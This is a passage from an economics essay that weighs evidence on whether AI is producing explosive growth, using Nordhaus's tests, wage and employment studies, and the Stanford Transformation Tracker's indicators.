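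At Nordhaus's elasticity of substitution of 1.25, wages grow at 80% of the pace of productivity, and at an elasticity of 2 they grow at 50%. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, the elasticity is infinite and wages stall, because an extra machine doesn't make a worker more useful.

Growth in the simulation passes 20% a year when labour's share falls to 20%. If the share starts at 60% and the elasticity is 1.25, output per worker has by then risen 243-fold and wages 81-fold.

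Productivity and labour's share together determine the average wage in terms of what workers produce, so wage growth combines two of the other signs and isn't independent evidence. The gap between wages and productivity is still useful, because in the model it depends on how well machines replace people.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, also argue that wages can rise while labour's share of output falls. Automation gives workers a smaller part of output but makes output larger, so for any amount of capital per worker there is a labour share that maximises wages. They estimate that labour's share is above that level in the United States and 11 other rich countries. In the American data, a 1% fall in labour's share raises wages 2.4%, and the falling share accounts for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They expect wages to fall if labour's share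 falls because of market power, since workers then lose income without any gain in output.

Their general point holds, but the size of their estimate depends on the units they use for capital. In the simplest version of their model, with an elasticity of one, a 1% fall in labour's share changes wages by (labour's share × ln k − 1) per cent, where k is capital per hour of work. With a labour share of 62% and $200 of capital per hour, wages rise 2.3%. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars makes k 0.2, and wages then fall 2.0%. A real effect cannot depend on the choice of units, so the 16% estimate is not reliable.

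### When automation outruns capital

Herbert Simon argued in 1965 that when a new technology lowers the cost of production, competing firms bid for workers and capital until costs equal prices again, so either wages or the return on capital must rise. He assumed that savers would supply enough capital to keep its return steady, so the gains would go to workers. But if capital is slow to arrive, its return rises and wages can fall.

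Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model wage growth as a race between automation and capital accumulation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do. Work in the model consists of tiny tasks that require different amounts of computation, and machines can do more demanding ones as computing improves. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, so workers are scarce and well paid while plenty of tasks remain that only people can do. Once too few remain, some people have to take tasks that machines also do, and competition pulls everyone's wage down to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

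Wages hit their floor when machines can do a fraction K/(K + L) of all tasks, where L is the number of workers and K is capital, counted in units that each do one worker's work. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per worker and machines that can do 61% of tasks. With that much capital, wages would hit the floor when machines could do 82% of tasks, and would then be about 64% below their starting level. Even at the start, any further automation would lower wages if the capital stock stayed fixed.

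| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise about 2% a year, close to output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

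In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows 18% a year while wages do not grow. Wages never collapse in Nordhaus's model because he held the elasticity at 1.25 throughout. In Korinek and Suh's model, people and machines become perfect substitutes at the point where the last workers find jobs, which is enough to stop wage growth under the wage rule.

If some tasks always remain, faster automation at first helps workers and then hurts them. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, long-run wage growth is twice the rate at which machines take over the remaining tasks, up to a rate of 9% a year, when wages and output both grow 18%. If machines take over 12% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow only 12%, and at 18% or more they stop growing. Output keeps growing 18% in all these cases. (Korinek and Suh write that labour's share goes to one in the middle range, but if wages grow more slowly than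 output it must go to zero.)

These growth rates require households to save 56% of output. At the 20% saving rate in the earlier examples, saving would only just replace worn-out capital once automation was nearly complete, and growth would stop. Rising wages are therefore harder to achieve than the table suggests.

Scarce minerals worsen the outlook for wages. If minerals account for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, because the shortage slows capital accumulation. Automating research has the opposite effect. Even after their pay collapses, workers earn as much as a machine does, so their wages rise as research makes machines more productive. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of this case, wages and output begin to grow explosively shortly after year ten. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that wages could rise or fall under full automation,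 depending on natural resources, returns to scale and the direction of technical change.

A shortage of chips could temporarily lower wages. When AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks, there are at first too few chips to do them all. Each new chip replaces some workers, so wages fall while chips earn very high returns. Wages recover once there are enough chips for all the new tasks, because further investment then makes the remaining human work more productive.

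### Two kinds of worker

Average pay can rise rapidly while many people's pay falls sharply. Nordhaus sketched an extension of his model in which computers are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers but imperfect substitutes for skilled ones. Unskilled pay then falls at the same rate as the price of computing. If that price falls 10% a year, unskilled pay halves in under seven years, while skilled pay grows faster and faster. If unskilled workers won't accept wages below some minimum, perhaps because they can claim income support, they lose their jobs instead.

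Nordhaus's historical example is the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, whom employers prized for adding long columns of figures quickly. Calculating machines made their skill worthless. He also considered the reverse case, in which computers replace doctors and teachers but not manual workers. Professionals would then move into manual jobs, and workers would be more equal than in the first case.

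Korinek and Suh extend their model to cover a range of skills. In one version, a shrinking group of people who can do the hardest tasks earns more and more, while almost everyone else's pay falls to what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

### What each result would mean

Wages alone can't show whether a singularity is near, because stagnation and near-perfect automation can both keep wages flat. The table combines productivity with product wages (pay divided by the price of what workers produce).

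| Product wages | Productivity growing slowly | Productivity growing very fast |
|---|---|---|
| Soaring | Cannot last, because labour's share would reach 100% | Nordhaus's singularity, with machines as good but imperfect substitutes |
| Flat | Stagnation, or profits taking the gains | Machines have become near-perfect substitutes |
| Falling | A slump, growing market power, or automation that saves little | Automation is outrunning capital accumulation |

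Soaring wages would be the clearest evidence for the hypothesis. If product wages grew 10% a year for several years, productivity would almost certainly be growing about as fast or faster. Flat or falling wages would count against Nordhaus's version of the singularity, in which workers become rich. They would count against explosive growth in general only if productivity was also growing slowly.

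### Which wage to measure

Nordhaus measured wages as average hourly compensation divided by the price of output. Compensation includes benefits such as health insurance, which made up about 18% of American pay and benefits in the second quarter of 2026. If employers give raises mainly through benefits, wage figures understate the growth of compensation.

He also used the mean, which is the right measure for his one-worker model but would not show the collapse in the two-skill version. Suppose 70 of every 100 islanders are clerks earning $30 an hour and 30 are engineers earning $60. If the clerks' pay halves and the engineers' doubles, mean pay rises 19%, from $39 to $46.50, while the median falls 50%.

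Changes in who has a job can also move average pay. Suppose a firm has 90 experienced workers earning $50 an hour and 10 juniors earning $25. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, average pay rises about 1% although nobody gets a raise. This matters for AI because it may first affect the hiring of junior staff.

The last choice is which price index to use. Workers care about the price of what they buy, but an employer deciding between a person and a machine compares the person's pay with the price of what the firm sells. The growth models concern the employer's comparison, so Nordhaus's figures differ from the real wages in most news reports.

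### American pay since 1960

Nordhaus found that product wages grew slightly faster in the 1990s and then slowed, so he marked the test negative.

| Average annual growth of product wages | 1960–1990 | 1990–2000 | 2000–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total economy | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Private business | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.5% |

The latest figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics also show slow growth in real wages. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly compensation in nonfarm business rose 4.2%. After adjusting for consumer price inflation of about 3.5%, it rose 0.7%, while productivity rose 2.4%.

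The gap of 1.7 percentage points may have arisen because consumer prices rose faster than output prices, or because labour's share fell. Only a fall in labour's share is relevant to Nordhaus's hypothesis. Separating the two effects requires the growth of output prices, which can be calculated from the labour share and labour costs per unit of output, since the labour share equals those unit costs divided by the price of output.

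Between the first and third quarters of 2026, labour's share fell from 53.7% to 52.7%, a 1.9% fall. Labour costs per unit fell only about 0.3%, so output prices must have risen about 1.6% in six months, or 3.2% a year. The middle row of the table assumes this pace held all year, and the other rows show how much the answer changes if it did not.

| Growth of output prices over the year | Growth of product wages | Part of the gap due to the price index | Part due to labour's falling share |
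|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.7% | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 3.5% | 0.7% | 0 | 1.7 points |

On the middle estimate, the choice of price index explains less than a fifth of the gap. Product wages grew about 1.0%, slower than in any of Nordhaus's periods for private business. With an elasticity of 1.25, his model gives wage growth of 1.9% for productivity growth of 2.4%. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4, well above most estimates, to give wage growth of 1.0%. As with the recent fall in labour's share, a simpler explanation is that prices rose before pay caught up.

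Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist at the insurer Nationwide, takes a similar view in Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026). She says that pay is growing but inflation is eroding it, and that higher productivity should let firms pay more in the long run. If she is right, product wages should grow faster once inflation falls. If they keep lagging while productivity grows quickly, it becomes more plausible that the cause is machines replacing workers.

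Pay also doesn't follow productivity closely across sectors. Over the same year, productivity in nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0% and their hourly compensation rose about 4.2%. In manufacturing, compensation rose 5.2% even though productivity fell 0.1%. Employers compete for many of the same workers, so a sector with fast productivity growth doesn't have to pay much more than the others. The wage rule therefore describes the whole economy better than it describes any one industry.

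### Pay and jobs in occupations exposed to AI

If AI is starting to replace people, the effect should appear first among the workers whose tasks it does best. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in records from the payroll company ADP. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how well language models could do their tasks.

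They found little effect on pay. After inflation, base salaries changed similarly across ages and levels of exposure to AI. Because a fall in junior hiring can distort averages, they also looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, for both older and young workers. Young people's starting pay showed no clear link with exposure. Base salary excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in well-paid exposed jobs, so these figures could leave out part of any change in pay.

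Employment changed much more than wages. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose about 10% in the other three. The exposed group is 19% smaller than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. In July 2025, that shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew about 6%. Firms mostly reduced hiring rather than dismissing more people.

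This looks more like the version of Nordhaus's two-skill model in which pay can't fall below a floor, so jobs disappear instead, although many of the young people affected have degrees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that pay may be slow to adjust. Alternatively, AI may have opposite effects on pay that cancel out. When it takes over the easy parts of a job, the remaining work needs more expertise and can pay more, but when it takes over the expert parts, pay can fall.

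How people use AI provides some evidence that it caused the employment gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate uses that hand a task over to AI from uses that help a person do it. Young workers' employment fell about 10% for each standard deviation of the first kind of use, and the effect shrank with age. Employment showed no such decline with the second kind. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms or adjust for remote work and for sensitivity to interest rates.

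Other results weaken the case:

- Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 to 9 points. In a sample of firms starting in 2021, it falls from 19 to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant. This adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.
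- Exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT. They gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 of those points only undid the earlier gain, but the decline continued for more than three years afterwards.
- ADP's clients are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap among young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance.

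Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of the effect in unemployment. They used the official monthly household survey, focusing on June to August 2026, when many graduates look for their first job and AI use at work was most widespread. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two points to the unemployment rate but did not change the result.

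Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop widens the employment gap in the payroll data but doesn't raise unemployment. In the ADP sample, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses. Graduates who change plans may still earn less than they would have, and comparing pay within occupations would miss that loss.

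Remote work is another possible cause. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where people can work from home. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements to show that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a decline in the junior share of new hires.

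Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would barely affect national wages. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The missing jobs therefore amount to at most about 1.2% of the total. If those jobs paid half the average wage, their absence would have raised average pay by about 0.6% over three and a half years.

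A broader effect would have to include experienced workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) and ADP now update the figures every month, and Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in AI-exposed occupations fell in June 2026. One month is too short to tell a new trend from noise, especially since employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations was still about 4% higher than in November 2022.

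## What the indicators show together

Nordhaus combined his tests by marking each one positive or negative and counting the marks. Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab apply a statistical rule to twelve series every month. Neither method shows a growth explosion under way. In both, the clearest positive results are capital's growing share of income and the growing share of software and research in the capital stock.

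### Nordhaus's count

In 2015 Nordhaus marked five of his seven tests negative and two positive. The indicators in the two positive tests were changing so slowly that, if their trends continued linearly, growth would not pass 20% a year for about a century. The 2017 revision uses a different list of tests but reaches much the same result.

| Test | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Negative |
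| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Positive, 100 years away, give or take 20 |
| Information capital's share of capital rises | Positive | Positive, more than 100 years away |
| Capital-output ratio rises faster and faster | Negative | Negative |
| Capital goods get cheaper faster and faster | Negative | Not counted |
| Wage growth speeds up | Negative | Not counted |
| Household spending shifts to goods that get cheaper | Negative | Not counted |
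| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above one) | – | Ambiguous |
| Official figures miss fast productivity growth | – | Negative |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists the same six tests for the 2021 article as the 2017 revision contains. Nordhaus reached the same verdict in both but worded it more cautiously in 2021. In the article's introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, he writes that the singularity is not near but calls this a "tentative conclusion", and he presents the tests as a source of early warnings.

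Nordhaus also looked briefly at the armed forces, which have an unusually strong incentive to replace people with machines. Pay's share of American defence spending had risen slightly over two decades, so that result was negative too.

In this system, a series gets a positive mark if it moves in the predicted direction, however slowly. A capital share that rose by 0.01 percentage points a year would pass. Nordhaus's extrapolations partly make up for this by showing how slow the movement was.

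In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson treated the results as a test of Nordhaus's model. He pointed out that the data contradicted four of its six supply-side predictions, and that the best estimates of the elasticity of substitution were below one. If the model has failed, its estimate that a singularity is a century away means little, because Nordhaus calculated it from the two predictions that happened to come true. Hanson added that many other models of a singularity were possible, but he thought this one set a good standard and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better. Some later models do, including Jones and Tonetti's, in which capital's share can stay flat for decades before growth explodes.

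### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched its scoreboard in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker. By July, the Lab had renamed it the Transformation Tracker and broadened the definition of what it tracks from explosive growth driven by AI to a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

The tracker includes three of Nordhaus's six tests: productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. The researchers left out the capital-output ratio. They also left out the elasticity of substitution, because timely estimates are hard to get, and unmeasured productivity, which they hope to add later using GDP-B. They divided information capital into three series. They added output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, two measures of energy use and two measures of capital's share along supply chains, but did not include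 wages.

The researchers first convert each share, s, into its log odds, log(s/(1 − s)). In Nordhaus's model, the log odds of capital's share rise in a straight line when effective capital per worker grows steadily. The researchers then fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allow good and bad periods to persist for a while. They use this trend to simulate many alternative histories, refit the trend to each one, and simulate what might have come after 2019. This gives a range of readings that could occur by chance, allowing for error in the original trend estimate.

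Finally, they compare the average of the past year's data with that range. A reading at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and the 95th as mild evidence. At or below the 20th percentile, the evidence is contradictory. Everything else is neutral. These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Indicator | Rating | The Lab's reason |
|---|---|---|
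| Capital's share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Software and R&D, share of business capital | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Information processing equipment, share of business equipment | Mild | Back to the level of the early 2000s |
| Software, share of software and R&D | Mild | Recovered since the pandemic and rising |
| Real interest rates | Mild | High, but not decisively outside the usual range |
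| Electricity generation | Mild | Slightly faster growth than usual |
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest in any sector | Neutral | Flat and below an earlier peak |
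| Primary energy consumption | Neutral | Growth near its historical average |

The Lab found no decisive evidence of transformation. The neutral rating for labour productivity seems to conflict with Brynjolfsson's view that faster growth has begun, but he was comparing 2025 with the weak decade before it. The tracker's range also reflects the boom that began in the late 1990s, and growth of 2% to 3% looks less unusual against that range.

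Federal Reserve staff reached a similar conclusion without using a scoreboard. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that companies making AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, but that AI has had little effect on national productivity. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The researchers think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

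### Old trends that count as new evidence

Both strong ratings went to series that were already rising before 2019. This is partly because the simulated values after 2019 vary around the level the fitted trend had reached in 2010, instead of continuing upwards along the trend.

Suppose capital's share on the island was 40% in 2010 and has risen 0.25 points a year since the 1990s, varying randomly around that trend with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Ignoring uncertainty about the trend, the 95th percentile is 1.645 × 1.5, or about 2.5 points, above the 2010 level. The trend alone carries the share past that mark in 2020. The island would get a strong rating two years before the release of ChatGPT and keep it for as long as the old trend lasted. If the researchers had instead extended the trend to 2026, they would have expected a share of 44% and rated that reading neutral.

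The Lab chose this rule because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence. Nordhaus's model gives this some support, since capital's share rises steadily during the early decades of an explosion. However, rising profit margins or a steady shift from wages to software spending would produce the same rise. The strong ratings show that these shares are now well above their 2010 levels, but not that anything changed when AI arrived.

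The same rule makes it harder for a series that was falling to get a good rating. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) shows that information processing equipment's share of business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since recovered. The share had to reverse its decline to get even a mild rating. That reversal is arguably better evidence of recent change than either of the strong ratings, though rising chip prices may account for part of the recovery.

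### Six out of twelve

By definition, a series with no real change since 2010 has a 20% chance of a mild or strong rating. Twelve such series would average 2.4 of these ratings, and the tracker had six. If the series were independent, the probability of six or more would be only about 2%. A single rating makes a large difference to this result. In May, when real interest rates were still rated neutral, the tracker had five, and the probability of five or more is about 7%.

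The series are far from independent. Software appears in two of them, so faster software investment could raise both. Electricity is part of total energy use, and output growth is labour productivity growth plus growth in hours. A boom in data-centre construction can raise the equipment share, electricity demand and perhaps interest rates together. All three measures of information capital were rated mild or strong, and they account for half of the positive ratings.

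If the twelve series were really four sets of three identical ones, two sets that were high by chance would be enough to produce six positive ratings. The probability of six or more would then be about 18%, compared with 2% if all twelve series were independent.

The two strong ratings could come from old trends alone. Without them, four of the remaining ten series were positive. Even if those ten were independent, chance would produce at least four positives about 12% of the time. Which six series are positive is more informative than how many. Information capital is taking a larger share of investment, as the hypothesis predicts, but the hypothesis is about faster growth, and all three growth rates are neutral.

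### Real interest rates

The real interest rate is the only one of the twelve indicators that depends directly on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that it should rise before transformative AI arrives. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In a standard textbook version of the argument, the real interest rate is

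r = ρ + γg + d

where ρ measures impatience, g is expected growth in consumption and d is the yearly chance of extinction. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at one, growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 20% implies 21%. With growth still at 2% but a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the rate is 8%. So a high reading could mean that investors expect either abundance or disaster.

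In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong.

Bond prices respond much less when investors think explosive growth is possible than when they are certain of it. The tracker uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected government bonds. If investors were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 20% after seven years, the formula would put that yield at 8.4%, the average of seven years at 3% and three at 21%. If they thought the jump had a 10% chance, the yield would be only about 3.4%. A bond's payout is worth less to people in a world where everyone is rich, but a 10% chance of such a world can lower the bond's price by at most about 10%. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently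 expect explosive growth, but weak evidence that they rule it out.

Other economists dispute whether rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which households differ. When AI automates most work in the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If Maresca is right, the signal would appear in the gap between returns on shares and bonds, and the Lab would be looking for the wrong sign. Uncertainty can also push rates down, since people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or unemployed may save more.

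Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula treats growth as more of what people already buy, but someone who expected a treatment for ageing in 2040 might save more now to afford it.

Long-term American bond yields typically fell around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks, according to a study summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). Under the standard theory, investors either lowered their growth forecasts or came to think some extreme outcome less likely. Neither fits a simple account in which investors increasingly expect faster growth. However, the study covers only a handful of release dates, and other news also moves bond markets.

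Nordhaus's model implies that real interest rates would rise as growth accelerated, although he wrote in 2017 that they would fall to zero. In the simulation that starts with capital earning 40% of income, the yearly return on capital after depreciation rises from 11% at the start to about 29% after 20 years and about 71% after 40. The Stanford researchers also expect rates to rise, because each machine produces more and more in an explosion.

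Theories differ on which way the rate should move, and ordinary causes such as government borrowing also affect it, so the mild rating in July deserves little weight.

### Electricity and energy

Energy use is worth tracking because a fast-growing stock of machines should need a lot of energy, even if computers become far more efficient. It is also easier to measure than productivity, because a kilowatt-hour does not change in quality.

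If the economy grew 20% a year while energy use grew 1%, energy use per unit of output would have to fall about 16% every year. The energy efficiency of computers has improved faster than that for decades, but that of furnaces, lorries and houses has not. The neutral rating for total energy use is therefore reasonable evidence against explosive growth in physical production, but weaker evidence against explosive growth confined to information.

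The mild rating for electricity could reflect data centres, but also electric cars, new factories or a hot summer. Electricity use rises when companies train and run AI models, whether or not the models make anyone more productive. Like the investment figures, it mainly measures how much AI people are building and using.

### Capital's share along a supply chain

The network-adjusted private capital share is the least familiar of the Lab's indicators. It is the part of each dollar spent on a product that becomes income from capital anywhere in the product's supply chain.

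Suppose a phone costs $100. The assembler spends $60 of this on a chip, pays $24 in wages and keeps $16 as income from its machines. The chipmaker spends $10 of its $60 on materials, pays $15 in wages and keeps $35. The materials firm pays $6 in wages and keeps $4. Capital's share is 40% at the assembler ($16 of the $40 in value it adds) but 55% for the whole phone ($16 + $35 + $4 of the $100).

For product i, the calculation is

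n(i) = k(i) + Σ a(i, j) × n(j)

where k(i) is the capital income its maker earns per dollar of sales, a(i, j) is what the maker spends on product j per dollar of sales, and n(j) is the same supply-chain share for product j. Because firms buy from one another in loops (chipmakers use computers, which contain chips), statisticians have to solve the equations for all products at once.

A share of 100% would mean that no one along the chain earned a wage. If the product were a machine for making machines, the economy would contain a loop that could reproduce itself without workers. That loop could begin growing explosively while it was still too small a part of the economy to change capital's share of all income much. The measure also traces rented equipment back to its owner, so a firm does not look less automated when it moves its computing to the cloud.

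The Lab tracks capital's share of income in electronics, a likely place for such a loop to start, and in whichever sector has the highest share. If machines were replacing people in making machines, both series should be rising too. Both are flat, and the highest share is below a peak it reached earlier this century. This weakens the case for reading the national capital share as a sign of automation. The result would be less conclusive if much of the change had happened in Asian chip factories that American accounts cover poorly.

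### Would the signs come too late?

The main objection to both scoreboards is that they use data from an economy in which people still do most of the work. In an example from Nordhaus, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none raises output per pilot without limit. Someone who had seen only the first cut would have no warning of the second cut's effect.

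In a discussion of the 2021 article on the Effective Altruism Forum, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant complained that it relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data and an opinionated model. David Roodman's model, the obvious alternative, fits a trend to long-run growth and makes fewer assumptions about its causes. But the participant thought recent data mattered for that model too, because periods of acceleration tend to cluster, and that some 40 years of relative stagnation should therefore push back Roodman's projection by at least 20 to 40 years.

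The economist Michael Spence worries that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics, according to *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026). Statistics could well miss better medical advice or free tutoring, but it is much harder to believe that they would miss growth of 20% a year, since the output missing from GDP would have to be many times larger than any of the estimates.

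How late the signs would come depends partly on how large AI companies' revenue is relative to the economy. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026). The total of $27 billion is about 0.34% of the roughly $8 trillion that the American economy produces in a quarter. The two companies' combined revenue had grown more than fivefold in a year, but even if all of the increase had been additional American output, it would have raised the economy's growth over that year by just under 0.3 percentage points.

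The next table shows what would happen if a sector of that size doubled every year while the rest of the economy grew 2.5%.

| Year | Sector's share of output at the start | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 7.1% |
| 6 | 8.8% | 11.1% |
| 7 | 15.8% | 17.9% |
| 8 | 26.9% | 28.7% |

For three years, total growth stays below the 4.0% that American business averaged in the 1990s. In the eighth year, it passes Nordhaus's threshold of 20%. So the objection is right that normal growth figures can't rule out an explosion within a decade. But even on this path, the figures would look abnormal about four years before growth reached 20%, so the tests would give some warning, though far less than the decades in Nordhaus's simulation.

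The table assumes that spending on AI will keep doubling even as AI gets cheaper, but nobody knows whether it will. In late November, the economist John Quiggin wrote in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) that demand for computing has for decades grown just fast enough to keep information technology's share of the economy broadly constant. If AI breaks that pattern and the share rises, AI could take over the economy. If it does not, coding and mathematics may change radically while much else stays the same, and most of the money invested in data centres will be lost. Quiggin finds the second outcome slightly more plausible at present but says no one can be sure. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, although 47% a quarter still compounds to more than fourfold a year.

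Past data are also more informative than the objection implies. According to Nordhaus, the cost of a standard computation fell 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, yet economic growth did not speed up. This is good evidence that cheap calculation alone is not enough to accelerate growth, though it leaves open what happens when machines can do other kinds of work.

Normal growth figures are strong evidence against a gradual explosion that has already begun, but little, if any, evidence against a sudden one still to come. Suppose the initial chances are 10% for the gradual explosion, 10% for the sudden one, and 80% for neither. Suppose also that growth figures would look normal 20% of the time if a gradual explosion had begun, and 80% of the time otherwise. Seeing normal figures should then lower the chance of the gradual explosion to about 3% and raise the chance of the sudden one slightly, to about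 11%.

A sudden change would at least affect several indicators at once. The most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, has AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year, labour's share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment, changes that would be very hard to detect.

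In the extreme scenario, labour's share would fall almost four points a year. The official measure for nonfarm business has recently fallen at nearly half that pace, but without the faster growth the scenario also requires.

The clearest sign of acceleration so far comes from inside an AI company. METR, an independent evaluator given access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In models where automated research sets off explosive growth, the acceleration would begin inside AI companies and barely show in the twelve national series for years. However, the estimate covers only tasks with clear measures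 of success, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outside economists therefore can't yet judge how far the speed-up would carry over into ordinary production.
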